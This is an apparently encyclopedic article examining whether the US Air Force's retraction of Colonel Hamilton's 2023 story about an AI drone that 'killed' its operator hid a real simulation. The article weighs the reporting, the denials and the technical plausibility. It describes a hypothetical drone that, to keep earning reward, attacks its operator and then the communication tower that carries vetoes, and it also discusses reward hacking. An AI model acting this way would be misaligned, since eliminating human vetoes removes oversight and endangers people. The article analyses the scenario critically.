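# Did the Air Force cover up a real test? The retraction of Colonel Hamilton's rogue-drone story

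## What Hamilton said, and how it was reported and withdrawn

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of artificial intelligence (AI) test and operations, told a defence conference in London about an AI-controlled drone that had "killed" its human operator in a simulation. The story spread around the world on 1 June. By the following morning the Air Force had denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton had said that he misspoke and had been describing a thought experiment. Some people concluded that the Air Force had issued a false retraction to hide a real test. Nobody has produced public evidence of such a test, but the retraction left gaps that could make people suspicious.

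### The officer and the conference

Hamilton's work was closely related to the story he told. He flew F-15 fighters before becoming a test pilot, and later commanded the F-35 test force at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, a biography from the conference organiser IDGA. He then directed the Air Force's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a unit that supplies AI technology to the Air Force and Space Force through a partnership with the university. On 26 July 2022 he took command of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The group tests conventional weapons on aircraft such as the F-15 and F-16, both in the laboratory and in open-air flight.

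The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* noted that he was also directly involved in Project VENOM. Under that project, the Air Force planned to fit six F-16s with software that could fly them. He kept his posts after the episode, and Air Force Materiel Command still identified him as both AI chief and group commander in a photograph caption of 8 January 2024.

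Hamilton spoke at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society, Britain's professional body for aerospace, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. Just under 70 speakers addressed more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the press. Business Insider dates Hamilton's talk to the second day.

No recording, transcript or slides of Hamilton's talk appear to be public. The only record of his words is the Society's written recap, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, the editor in chief and deputy editor of its magazine, AEROSPACE. The recap is a long article about two days of parallel sessions, and they warned readers that it could be no more than a snapshot. Hamilton gets a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet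 here already?", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* named the Society's podcast as a second channel for Hamilton's remarks, but that podcast is the two editors discussing their highlights of the summit, not a recording of Hamilton.

### The story

In Hamilton's story, the drone's job was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, the ground batteries that shoot down aircraft. It could identify a site, but a human operator made the final "go" or "no go" decision on each strike.

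In Hamilton's story, the drone was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Designers give a system points for some outcomes and take them away for others, and over many attempts the system comes to favour whatever actions earn it the most. Because nobody tells it how to earn the points, it can find a way its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, gave a harmless example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). A program learning to play the block-stacking game Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

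In Hamilton's story, a drone earned points by destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes kept it from earning them by refusing permission to strike. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said the trainers then changed the scoring so that killing the operator lost points. The new penalty did not cover the communication tower that the operator used to send the no-go order, so the drone destroyed the tower to stop the refusals. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without also discussing ethics.

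No one claimed, even in this first version, that a real person was hurt. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the drone attacked the operator "in the simulation", and Channel 4 pointed out, in a fact check published after the story came into doubt, that neither the operator nor the tower had existed. The dispute has always been about whether a computer exercise took place.

A simulation here means a computer model in which a system acts and its operators record the results. The military uses the word more loosely, and it can also cover war games played by people. The War Zone at first wondered whether Hamilton's test had been wholly virtual or partly live. A thought experiment is a scenario that people reason through but never run. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he had first taken Hamilton to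 be describing a thought experiment, or "BOGGSAT", a bunch of guys (and now gals) sitting around a table, asking "what if". A simulation can produce results that the people who set it up didn't expect, whereas in a thought experiment the drone attacks the operator because somebody imagined that it would.

The recap is fairly clear on this point, though it mixes Hamilton's words with Robinson and Bridgewater's summary. The phrase "simulated test" is theirs, while they quote Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" to spot and target missile sites. Some of the press then blurred the two. Vice and The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone 'kills' its operator in simulated test* (2023) both attributed to Hamilton the phrase "highly unexpected strategies", which the editors wrote. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* went further and reported that Hamilton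 "said he saw a simulated test". He is not on record as saying that. The claim probably comes from the editors' sentence that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone tasked" with the mission, where the subject of "saw" is the test, not Hamilton.

### From the first posts to the correction

Snippets of the recap, which was already online, began to circulate on Twitter on Thursday 1 June. One widely shared tweet, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*, retold the story in five short sentences. According to the tweet, the Air Force had trained an AI drone to destroy SAM sites, the drone attacked its operators, and after it was trained not to do that, it attacked communication towers. The word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot of the recap.

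News sites followed the same day with headlines that mentioned a simulation. Fox News's was "US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad", and Business Insider (then called Insider) ran Davis's *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator…*, a headline that went on to mention a military simulation. Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. At 8:37 that evening, Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and added details to stress that no actual person had died. The Guardian made a similar change about an hour after first publishing, replacing a drone that had "killed its operator" with one that had decided to "kill" its operator in a "virtual" test.

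Reporters meanwhile sought confirmation. Vice reported that the Society at this stage described the episode as a "simulated test", not a live one. Air Force Times reported that Defense News asked the 96th Test Wing, the parent unit of Hamilton's group, on the Thursday for an interview with him and learned that he was unavailable.

That night, Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokeswoman at the Pentagon, told Insider that the service had run no such simulation. The Guardian had added her statement by its second version, and Vice had added it by 12:55 a.m. on 2 June.

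The correction came a few hours later. Hamilton contacted AEROSPACE magazine, according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*, and the Society added a note to the recap and tweeted a link to it marked "UPDATED". Vice had revised its story again by 7:30 that morning. Its first and last changes to the headline were less than eleven hours apart.

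Other newsrooms changed their headlines too. Fox's new headline began *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*, and Insider changed its headline to describe the colonel as backtracking. On 3 June the Guardian ran "US colonel retracts comments on simulated drone attack 'thought experiment'". The War Zone put a new headline and an update above its original article, which still discussed the test as something that had happened. Boing Boing's *USAF colonel changes his story about simulated AI drone murder* (2023) directed readers to its post from the day before, which still contained Hamilton's original quotations.

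Fact-checkers reached their verdicts by 5 June. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated the claim false for the American site PolitiFact. The British site Full Fact was slightly more cautious in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). It could not check which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, but it found no evidence that the story had happened as first described, since the original source had now disowned it.

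### The official wordings

The Air Force and Hamilton both said the test had never taken place, but their explanations of how the story had gone wrong differed.

| Date in 2023 | Who, and to whom | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 1–2 June | Stefanek, to Insider | The Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations"; the comments were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal" |
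| 2 June | Stefanek, in the statement carried by Air Force Times | "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" |
| 2 June | Hamilton, through the Society's correction | He "mis-spoke"; the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment", and it came "from outside the military" |
| By 14 June | An unnamed Air Force spokesperson, to DefenseScoop | The service clarified Hamilton's statement after "inaccurate reporting occurred" |

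The Guardian and Fox News initially published Stefanek's denial without her sentence about a thought experiment. That sentence appears in the copies she gave to Vice, The War Zone and Full Fact, so it may have been added later. The rest of her statement was a line about the Air Force's commitment to "ethical and responsible use of AI technology".

The correction is partly in the Society's own words. The Society wrote that Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'" and that the scenario was based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes" rather than an actual Air Force simulation. Hamilton himself said, "We've never run that experiment," and added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also told the Society that the service had not tested weaponised AI "in this way (real or simulated)". This is the broadest of the denials because it covers live trials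 as well as simulations, though "in this way" limits it to the kind of test in the story. He maintained that the example, even if hypothetical, showed the "real-world challenges" that AI brings.

The blame thus shifted from people who had taken a remark out of context to the colonel's choice of words, and two weeks later to the reporting. These explanations can be reconciled, since a speaker may phrase an anecdote badly and reporters may then make it worse. But no official explained how they fitted together, and believers in a cover-up would emphasize the differences.

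No one said whose thought experiment it had been, either. Full Fact could not find any details of it or where outside the military it came from, and The War Zone was still asking the Air Force about the experiment's context when it last updated its article. When DefenseScoop asked for more information or an interview with Hamilton, the spokesperson's one-sentence reply contained the remark about inaccurate reporting and a promise to look for opportunities to share information about AI "when it becomes available".

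## The case that the retraction hid a real test

People who distrusted the retraction made different claims. Some thought only that the Air Force was managing an embarrassment, which would not require a hidden test, since press officers can also handle a false story badly. Others believed the Air Force had run the simulation and was now denying it. There were also reports that a drone had killed a real person. Only a hidden simulation or death would be a cover-up, but people easily shifted from one claim to another.

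### Who doubted the retraction

MLClark, a user of the social network CounterSocial, wrote that Hamilton had not sounded like he was describing a thought experiment and that the Air Force was "managing a PR crisis", which MLClark found more worrying than a simulation going wrong. When another user replied that nobody had been hurt, MLClark answered that the Air Force's denial of even a simulation was "what's giving me pause".

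Some commenters on the technology forum Slashdot openly doubted the denial. Under Slashdot's *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator* (2023), one wrote that anyone would expect the Air Force to "deny, deny, deny!" Another responded to the denial with "Of course they would." A self-described "old expert systems guy" suggested how such a simulation might have worked and asked whether the fake news was the first report or the retraction. Many others in the thread thought the original story had never made sense.

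Some publications also left the question open. Tom's Hardware reported the denial but said that "we've seen enough about-faces on far less critical issues" to wonder whether the simulation had taken place and what the Air Force could gain by backtracking. It added, perhaps sarcastically, that the best strategy was to blame human "miscommunication". Jordan Sekulow of the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, covered the story in an article and a video broadcast on 2 June. *What Is Happening?* (Sekulow, 2023) said the Air Force was "trying to play cleanup" and asked whether the public could trust it when it downplayed what had happened. The article quoted Stefanek's denial but not Hamilton's correction of the same day.

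None of these people offered a document, a witness or the name of a test, and no one seems to have developed the claim into a more detailed theory since. When Stratton and Kehrt retold the episode later in 2023 for The War Horse, a military news site, they reported the denial without disputing it. They noted only that Hamilton's correction did not rule out such a scenario.

### Hamilton's wording

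The best evidence for a hidden simulation is the way Hamilton told the story. "We were training it in simulation," he said, and after the drone had killed its operator, "We trained the system" not to do that. He went on like this for ten sentences in the recap. People who say they misspoke have usually got a word or a number wrong. The "we" is also hard to reconcile with a thought experiment that came from outside the military. Hamilton was in charge of AI testing, so his listeners had every reason to take "we" literally.

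Kevin Drum, an American political blogger, made much the same argument in Jabberwocking's *When AI goes rogue*. Hamilton first described training, a simulation and an unexpected result, but in the correction there had been no training or simulation, and the outcome was now so obvious that there was little point in running one. Drum called this "very peculiar" and asked, "What really happened here?"

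However, a lecturer telling an invented story may say "imagine" once and then carry on in the past tense, and "So what did it do?" sounds like the build-up to a punchline. The recap may have left out an opening remark that marked the story as hypothetical, but then it is odd that Hamilton did not mention it. The correction did not accuse Robinson and Bridgewater of misquoting him, and Robinson publicised it on Twitter himself (Dillard, 2023, *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*), so Hamilton probably did tell the story as if it had happened.

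That still leaves open whether it had. In the quotes, Hamilton gives no date, place or project and doesn't say how many attempts the drone needed before it found the trick, although the recap may have cut such details. He could have heard the scenario elsewhere and told it as his own team's experience to make it livelier. Or he could have been describing a war game with no AI in it, as one of Drum's commenters had heard second-hand.

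### The changing explanations

Within a day, the official account changed from remarks "taken out of context" to a thought experiment, and then to a colonel who "mis-spoke". Stefanek's word "anecdotal" made the account less convincing, because an anecdote is normally a story about something that happened. In *“I’m sorry, Dave, I can’t do that.” AI “kills” human operator*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one poster objected that the comments were obviously anecdotal, since they were an anecdote. The poster asked whether Stefanek meant "hypothetical", and wrote that the events had either happened or they hadn't.

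The same poster noticed that the first sentence of her statement was "pretty unequivocal" on that question. The explanation of how the story had gone wrong kept changing, but officials never backed away from the denial itself. If they had been conceding more under pressure, each denial would probably have been narrower than the last. Hamilton's was broader than Stefanek's because it also covered live tests.

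The explanation may have changed for a fairly ordinary reason. Stefanek first wrote that "it appears" the colonel's comments were taken out of context, which reads like a guess made before she had spoken to him. Hamilton gave his own explanation some hours later. But if Stefanek was guessing about what Hamilton had meant, she may not have known much about what his testers had done either.

### What headquarters could have known

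The War Zone raised this problem in its first update, writing that the press office at Air Force headquarters might not have much visibility into "a relatively obscure test at Eglin", especially one run entirely on computers. Stefanek denied the simulation on behalf of the whole Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, the same night the story spread. The two services had at least 80 AI projects, according to a federal count in Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), and it is hard to believe that anyone checked them all that evening.

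This is a good reason not to rely on Stefanek's denial alone, but at most it shows that she could have been wrong. It is a poor argument for a cover-up, because a press officer cannot hide a test she has never heard of.

The War Zone was also responding to Stefanek's first statement and did not yet have Hamilton's. Hamilton commanded the test group at Eglin, so he was much better placed than Stefanek to know about an obscure simulation there. The cover-up claim requires him to have told the truth in London on 24 May and then, on 2 June, to have lied or agreed to let others lie in his name. A contractor or university might have run something similar without his knowledge, and Full Fact could not rule that out. But then he could not have been describing it to the conference, and his denial on behalf of the Air Force would have been honest.

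### The unanswered requests

Reporters learned little beyond the official statements. Vice received no immediate reply from the 96th Test Wing or from the AI Accelerator that Hamilton used to run, and The War Zone had not heard from the wing when it updated its story. The wing told Defense News only that Hamilton was unavailable. Stefanek did not respond to PolitiFact. Two weeks later, DefenseScoop requested an interview and received the one-sentence reply about inaccurate reporting. During those weeks, no reporter seems to have been able to question Hamilton, the one person who could have explained where the story came from.

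Some of this silence means very little. Vice and The War Zone published within hours, partly overnight, and a local press office may well have left a worldwide story to headquarters. Stefanek did send statements to several outlets.

The refusal in mid-June is harder to excuse, and even people who believed the retraction thought the Air Force had handled it badly. Shanahan told DefenseScoop he hoped the service would let Hamilton sit down with 20 defence reporters, though he doubted it would. He called the episode "a lost opportunity" to explain how the military tests AI. Scharre said the Defense Department's instinct is often to "put up this defensive shield and not engage", which he considered unhelpful. Yet Shanahan did not think the drone attack could have happened as described, and Scharre thought Hamilton had only worded a point about AI safety imprecisely. If the department often responds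 this way, its silence about Hamilton's story is weak evidence that it had something to hide.

### The motive

The Air Force had reasons to want the story gone. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, set out the main one in Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*. For a decade the Pentagon had told the public that a human being would always make the decision to use lethal force. In Hamilton's story, the drone killed the human who made that decision. Ackerman wrote that if Hamilton had not misspoken, a system of the kind the Pentagon had spent years exploring had overridden an authorised user, if only in simulation.

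The story of an Air Force AI that killed its operator was also awkward because the service was seeking money for self-flying aircraft. According to Air Force Times, the Air Force planned to spend roughly $120 million over five years on the self-flying F-16s of Project VENOM. It was asking for nearly $50 million of that in the 2024 budget, along with 118 staff positions to support the work at Eglin, Hamilton's base.

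The Air Force would have wanted to correct a false report about a killer drone at least as much as it would have wanted to bury a true one, so its motive to avoid embarrassment doesn't help show whether the test happened.

The Air Force may also have had little reason to lie about a real simulation. The user who replied to MLClark pointed out that a simulation is where you want your AI to misbehave. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that one of her first reactions to the story was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". The Air Force could have said the same thing and presented the result as a success for its testers. If the cover-up claim is right, it instead told a lie that anyone who had worked on the simulation could expose.

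Hamilton's correction would also be an odd way to cover up a test, because he still called the rogue drone a "plausible outcome". A press office trying to reassure people about armed AI would hardly want that repeated. Ackerman focused on this point and argued that the denial missed Hamilton's warning.

### Reports that looked like corroboration

Several articles seemed to add evidence for a real test. Their details all lead back to the same few paragraphs of the recap.

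Defense One mistakenly reported that Hamilton had seen the test, which would make him an eyewitness. Ackerman seems to have misread the recap in the same way. He also put the words "simulated test he saw" in quotation marks and linked to the recap as his source, but the recap doesn't contain that phrase. A saved copy of the original article by Robinson and Bridgewater, without the correction, doesn't contain it either, so the Society didn't remove it when it added the correction.

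Tom's Hardware wrote that the drone had turned on its controller "at several points in several simulations", and repeated the idea in quotation marks without naming a speaker. If this had happened in several simulations, it would be much harder to explain Hamilton's story as a slip of the tongue. But Tom's Hardware cited the Society's report for his account, and that report describes one simulated test with two rounds of training. Tom's Hardware may have treated the second round, in which the drone attacks the tower, as a separate simulation.

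The news site Improve the News, which printed two opposing interpretations of the story, came closest to claiming a second incident. According to one, there might have been some confusion, but "a very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen". Its evidence was "another report" from the London summit, in which a drone attacked a command tower and its operator. That report was of Hamilton's same talk, and the interpretation treated the second half of his story as a separate event. The opposing interpretation was also careless in stating that Hamilton had based his story on the "paperclip maximizer", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. Vice and Tom's Hardware had drawn that comparison, but none of the official statements mentioned it.

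Other reports kept the language of the original story. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone Didn’t Try to Kill* reported that Hamilton had misspoken "when he outlined the creepy test results", which implied that a test had produced results. An Instagram video posted on 2 June, which Tuquero examined for PolitiFact, showed the YouTuber Philip DeFranco telling the story as fact. As Channel 4 pointed out, the only source was Hamilton, who had taken the story back, but someone who saw several of these reports in one day could easily have thought that several sources agreed.

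### The version with a death

The idea that a real person had died came mostly from headlines. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023), a fact check of media in the Balkans, collected several headlines that presented the killing as real, such as "A drone controlled by artificial intelligence killed the operator!" The articles themselves said it was a simulation. Two sites, Dnevni plus and Bosnainfo, ran headlines about a real attack even though their articles included the Air Force's denial.

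Some American sites described the coverage in similar terms. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* said the incident was "widely reported as involving a real fatality". According to Legal Insurrection's *U.S. Air Force Shoots Down Story that AI Drone ‘Killed its Operator’* (2023), social media and news outlets were full of reports that a drone had killed a service member in an exercise, but the article it quoted was about a "simulated mission". Few people, if any, seem to have argued that the Air Force was concealing a death.

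Ackerman, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, allowed that the Air Force might be lying to conceal a test. But he thought the death of a service member or contractor "would not be concealed for long", because the first person killed in this way would end up in the history books. The person's family and colleagues would also know about the death.

Hamilton's story makes little sense if someone really died. After the drone kills its operator, the trainers take away some points and run it again. Nobody would do that with another operator after a colleague's death. These arguments do not rule out a hidden simulation, which would have killed no one and might have involved only a handful of people.

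## The case that no such test was run

The cover-up claim depends partly on whether a simulated drone would have behaved as Hamilton described. It could have, but only under fairly unusual rules, and only if somebody had built the simulation to allow the attack.

### The scoring

Hamilton gave no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose that a drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and that its operator vetoes four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. If silence counts as permission, a drone that kills the operator at the start can destroy all ten sites and earn 100. That is 40 points more than obeying, so a penalty of less than 40 would still leave the drone ahead. A penalty of 50 would leave it with 50 points, fewer than it earns by obeying. In the second half of Hamilton's story, the drone destroys the communication tower instead, which could still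 earn it 100 points if there were no penalty for doing so.

If the drone needs an explicit "go" before each strike, it has no reason to attack the operator. If it kills the operator at the start, nobody can give it permission and it earns 0. If it waits to do so until it has used its six approvals, it earns 60, the same as it would by obeying.

It is not clear whether Hamilton had in mind a drone that must wait for permission to fire or one that may fire unless told not to. In the recap, a human gives the final "go" or "no go", and Hamilton's operator says "Yes, kill that threat", which suggests that the drone needs permission. Yet he also said that the drone destroyed the tower so that the operator could not stop it, which only makes sense if it may fire unless told not to. He may have been simplifying for an audience.

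The drone in Hamilton's story fires at its operator without permission, so its weapons must have worked without the operator's approval. It could therefore have ignored the veto and bombed the site. To make killing the operator the better choice, the designers would have had to cancel the points for destroying a vetoed site, or impose a penalty, while still awarding points when no order arrived. Someone could write a program like that, carelessly or on purpose, but it would be a poor model of how an armed drone gets permission to strike.

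### What the drone could have learned

To learn by trial and error to attack its operator, the drone would have had to fire at the operator in at least one attempt, probably by chance, and then score more points than usual. That could happen only if someone had programmed the simulation to include the operator as an object the drone could destroy, and to stop the vetoes when it did. The tower would have had to be programmed the same way. In a simpler simulation, the veto would be a line of code with no location, so the drone would have nothing to shoot at.

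A detailed combat simulator might already include command posts and radio links, since armies try to destroy those in real wars. A drone training in that simulator might come across its own side's posts and links. But the operators of large military drones often sit far from the battlefield, and a realistic simulation would put them out of range.

An accidental discovery is therefore unlikely. A test built to show the problem is much easier to imagine, because its designers would place the operator and the tower within the drone's reach and choose scoring rules that rewarded attacking them. Such a test wouldn't need a sophisticated AI, so the technology doesn't rule it out, but its designers would have expected the result.

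### The experts' doubts

Scharre, who gave the Tetris example, told DefenseScoop that he was sceptical when he first heard the story. He said that reinforcement learning often produces surprising behaviour, but rarely because a system has understood its situation and turned on its controller. More often, the system takes its instructions literally or finds a hack in its reward system. A drone could attack its operator without any such understanding if the operator were just another object whose destruction raised its score, as in the illustration above. Scharre's point still makes the story less likely, because the story is closer to science fiction than to the failures researchers usually see.

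One of those failures appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled endlessly in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. Researchers were still finding reward hacking in leading AI models in 2025 and 2026.

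IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* linked the boat to Hamilton's drone and said that OpenAI had already seen AI agents "acting the same way". That comparison goes too far, because the boat had no supervisor to get rid of and it exploited targets that the game's makers had put there for players to hit. The race makes it plausible that a drone would chase points at the expense of its mission, but it is not a precedent for a drone attacking its supervisor.

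Shanahan was more certain than Scharre. He told DefenseScoop it was "such a stretch" to believe that the events were anything but fictional, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". That process comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, which requires testing and senior review. But the process is meant to keep faulty weapons out of the field, and simulation is one way to find the faults. The directive is therefore a good reason to think that the Air Force would not have deployed Hamilton's drone, but it does little to show that nobody simulated one.

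*US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that a BBC journalist called experts in defence and AI on the morning of 2 June and found them all "very sceptical". One thought the story was missing "important context". Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, said engineers add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. That safeguard is for real aircraft, and a simulation could leave it out.

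None of these people claimed to know what tests the Air Force had run in 2023. Shanahan had retired three years earlier, and both he and Scharre had helped shape the Pentagon's approach to AI and autonomous weapons. Their doubts concern the story's plausibility and are fairly consistent with its technical problems.

### Possibilities in between

Hamilton might have been describing a tabletop exercise, as Shanahan's first guess suggests. In such an exercise, people talk through a scenario without running an AI system, which is more than one person's idea but less than training an AI. One player might speak for the drone and propose killing the operator. The organiser would reply that this now loses points, and the player would go for the tower instead. Hamilton's story has the same back-and-forth, and someone who had sat through such an exercise might well say that "we" had trained the system.

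Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, gave DefenseScoop a statement consistent with the view that no test was run. He called the thought experiment an example of the Defense Department "thinking through hypothetical safety issues now, even before a simulation". This seems to imply that the department came up with the scenario, although Hamilton said it came from outside the military. Horowitz may only have meant that an Air Force officer was discussing it. He didn't describe an exercise, and no one has named one.

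The BBC reported another suggestion, made on social media, that if anyone had run the experiment, it was probably a planned scenario in which the drone followed a script and did not learn from earlier attempts. A programmer could animate such an attack to illustrate a lecture or train operators. In that case, Stefanek could have said, with some justification, that the Air Force had conducted no such AI simulation, even though a scripted scenario had run on a computer.

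The simplest possibility is that Hamilton heard the scenario from someone else and told it as the Air Force's own work. This agrees with his correction and explains why he said "we". It also explains why the story has a neat twist but vague rules about permission, since people who repeat a story tend to remember its twist better than its technical details. The weakness of this explanation is that nobody knows who he heard it from.

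### The missing source

No one seems to have found a version of the story from before May 2023 with the same drone, missile sites, operator and tower. Finding one would do much to settle the matter.

The problem Hamilton described was already known to AI researchers. A system that earns points for finishing a task can score higher by resisting anyone who might stop it, and Hamilton's drone is a military example of this problem. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had studied how to design AI systems that neither seek nor avoid human interruption. Hamilton had run an AI research unit at MIT and could have come across the idea in a lecture, a paper or a conversation.

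Another possibility is that Hamilton's story came from fiction. In *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* (2023), a MetaFilter forum thread started by the user They sucked his brains out!, a commenter pointed to a short story by the science fiction writer Peter Watts as a precedent. There is no sign that Hamilton had read it.

### The limits of the denial

Stefanek denied "any such AI-drone simulations", and Hamilton said that the Air Force had not tested weaponised AI "in this way". A suspicious reader could take either phrase as a loophole. The Air Force could have truthfully denied the version in the recap if, for example, the drone in a real test had hunted tanks or jammed its operator's radio.

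Officials needed some qualification, however, because the American military did train and test AI pilots in simulators. Hamilton liked to mention a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI software flew against human pilots in a simulator. The software "won by a landslide", in the words of Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast that later interviewed him. If Stefanek had denied all simulations with AI aircraft, reporters could have quickly disproved it. Hamilton's other sentence, "We've never run that experiment", is also hard to reconcile with a version of the test that used tanks.

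The denial's scope matters more, because Stefanek spoke only for the Air Force and the Space Force, not for the Army, the Navy, DARPA, contractors, universities or allied governments. Full Fact had noticed this gap.

It can also be unclear whether a project belongs to the Air Force or to one of its partners. Hamilton's old unit, the AI Accelerator, sponsored *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose author said the research matched "my passions and work within the Air Force". If someone in that position had written a small rogue-drone simulation in 2022, one official might have called it an Air Force simulation and another a university project.

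The possibility hardest to rule out is that a contractor or a university ran a small demonstration, which Hamilton knew about and described in London. The statement that the Air Force had never run the experiment would then be true, but Hamilton would have misled the public by calling it a "thought experiment". There is no evidence of such a demonstration, and it remains possible mainly because the official statements were too short to exclude it.

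### Witnesses and records

If the Air Force had run the simulation, people would have had to write the program, choose the scoring and look at the results, and others would have heard about it afterwards. None of them has come forward publicly in the three and a half years since Hamilton told the story. People do keep secrets for that long, especially when the law requires it. But a cover-up doesn't fit well with what happened, whether or not the test was classified. If it was classified, Hamilton disclosed it at a conference with journalists in the room, and one would expect an investigation or at least the loss of his job. If it was unclassified, the people who worked on it could have talked about it with much less to fear.

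A real test would probably also have left records, such as a test plan, a contract or a slide of results. If Hamilton merely misspoke, the records should instead include messages between press officers trying to find out what he meant. The emails that Stefanek and Hamilton sent on 1 and 2 June 2023 would be the obvious place to look for either, but no records about the story appear to have been released.

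Even a successful request for documents might not help much. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory blacked out whole pages of the documents its reporters requested about a different project, for which the lab had paid more than $100,000 to a company that sells generative AI services. Nobody had accused that project of going wrong. If the Air Force is this secretive about a fairly small contract, blacked-out pages about Hamilton's drone would tell us very little.

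### Hamilton's later career

Hamilton's career shows no sign of punishment. He still held both of his posts when Airman Magazine, an official Air Force publication, released a 70-minute interview with him on 30 January 2024 (Eddins 2024, *At Altitude*). The accompanying article does not mention the London talk, but Eddins complains in it that films and social media show AI systems developing feelings and turning violently on their creators, which he says shapes how people see military AI.

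Hamilton kept his job, as one would expect if he had made an honest mistake. This would also fit a cover-up in which the Air Force wanted to keep him on its side, but it counts against the idea that he had leaked a classified test. If the Air Force was worried about what he might reveal, it took a strange risk in letting him give long interviews about AI.

Unlike Airman Magazine, Behind the Wings does not belong to the Air Force. Hamilton spoke to its hosts while he was still chief of AI test and operations. According to their summary, he blamed a "Hollywood Bias" for making AI seem scarier than it is, and said that AI is just software and maths that follows very narrow rules set by humans. This is more reassuring than what he said in London, though the drone in that story also followed its rules, which its designers had written badly.

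Hamilton has since retired from the Air Force and written a book, and Ecosystemic Futures' *AI and Autonomous Systems* introduced him as the chief executive of a company called STEM-ed. Another podcast episode, Davies's *Will AI replace fighter pilots?*, has a chapter called "Thought Exercise Presentation", followed by one about keeping an AI drone from hitting a bus. The titles suggest that Hamilton likes to teach with invented scenarios, which would make his correction easier to believe. But this was after the London incident, when he had good reason to label a thought exercise clearly.

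A retired officer can speak more freely than a serving one, although he must still protect classified information. Hamilton does not seem to have withdrawn his correction, and no new account of the rogue drone appears in the published descriptions of these interviews.

### What Eglin was testing

Eglin's work on AI aircraft was public in 2023. Besides the self-flying F-16s of Project VENOM, the Air Force was preparing the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental combat drone. The Valkyrie first flew under AI control on 25 July, two months after Hamilton's talk, and the Air Force released a photograph. Neither project, as publicly described, involved a drone that hunted missile sites while an operator vetoed its strikes. But both show that Hamilton's colleagues were working on armed or potentially armed aircraft that could fly themselves, so a simulation of such a mission would not have been out of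 place at Eglin. An AI-enabled drone fired a live missile in July 2026, but this does not contradict Hamilton's statement, which he made three years earlier.

Nathan Wood, an ethicist at Ghent University who studies autonomous weapons, accepted that the simulation had never happened, but argued in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023) that a simulated drone attacking its operator would be an ordinary finding. The drone would fail the Pentagon's review, and the testers would fix it. He also saw promise in the drone's behaviour, because armed forces want autonomous systems that can find new ways around obstacles, as long as designers keep those methods lawful and safe.

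On this view the Air Force had little to hide, but Wood also gave a reason why developers might hide such a result anyway. In 2007 the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood imagined that if the manufacturer had known about the fault and feared that the public would demand an end to the programme, it could have kept quiet and made sure the aircraft never crossed the line. He worried that outrage over stories like Hamilton's would lead weapons developers to conceal their failures in the same way.

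The story did cause outrage. Wood quoted critics of autonomous weapons who said, even after the retraction, that the case showed an "urgent need" for international law. Someone at the Air Force could have foreseen that reaction and decided to hide a true result, but only after the officer in charge of AI testing had described it to a room that included reporters, apparently without expecting trouble.

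## Why the suspicion lasted

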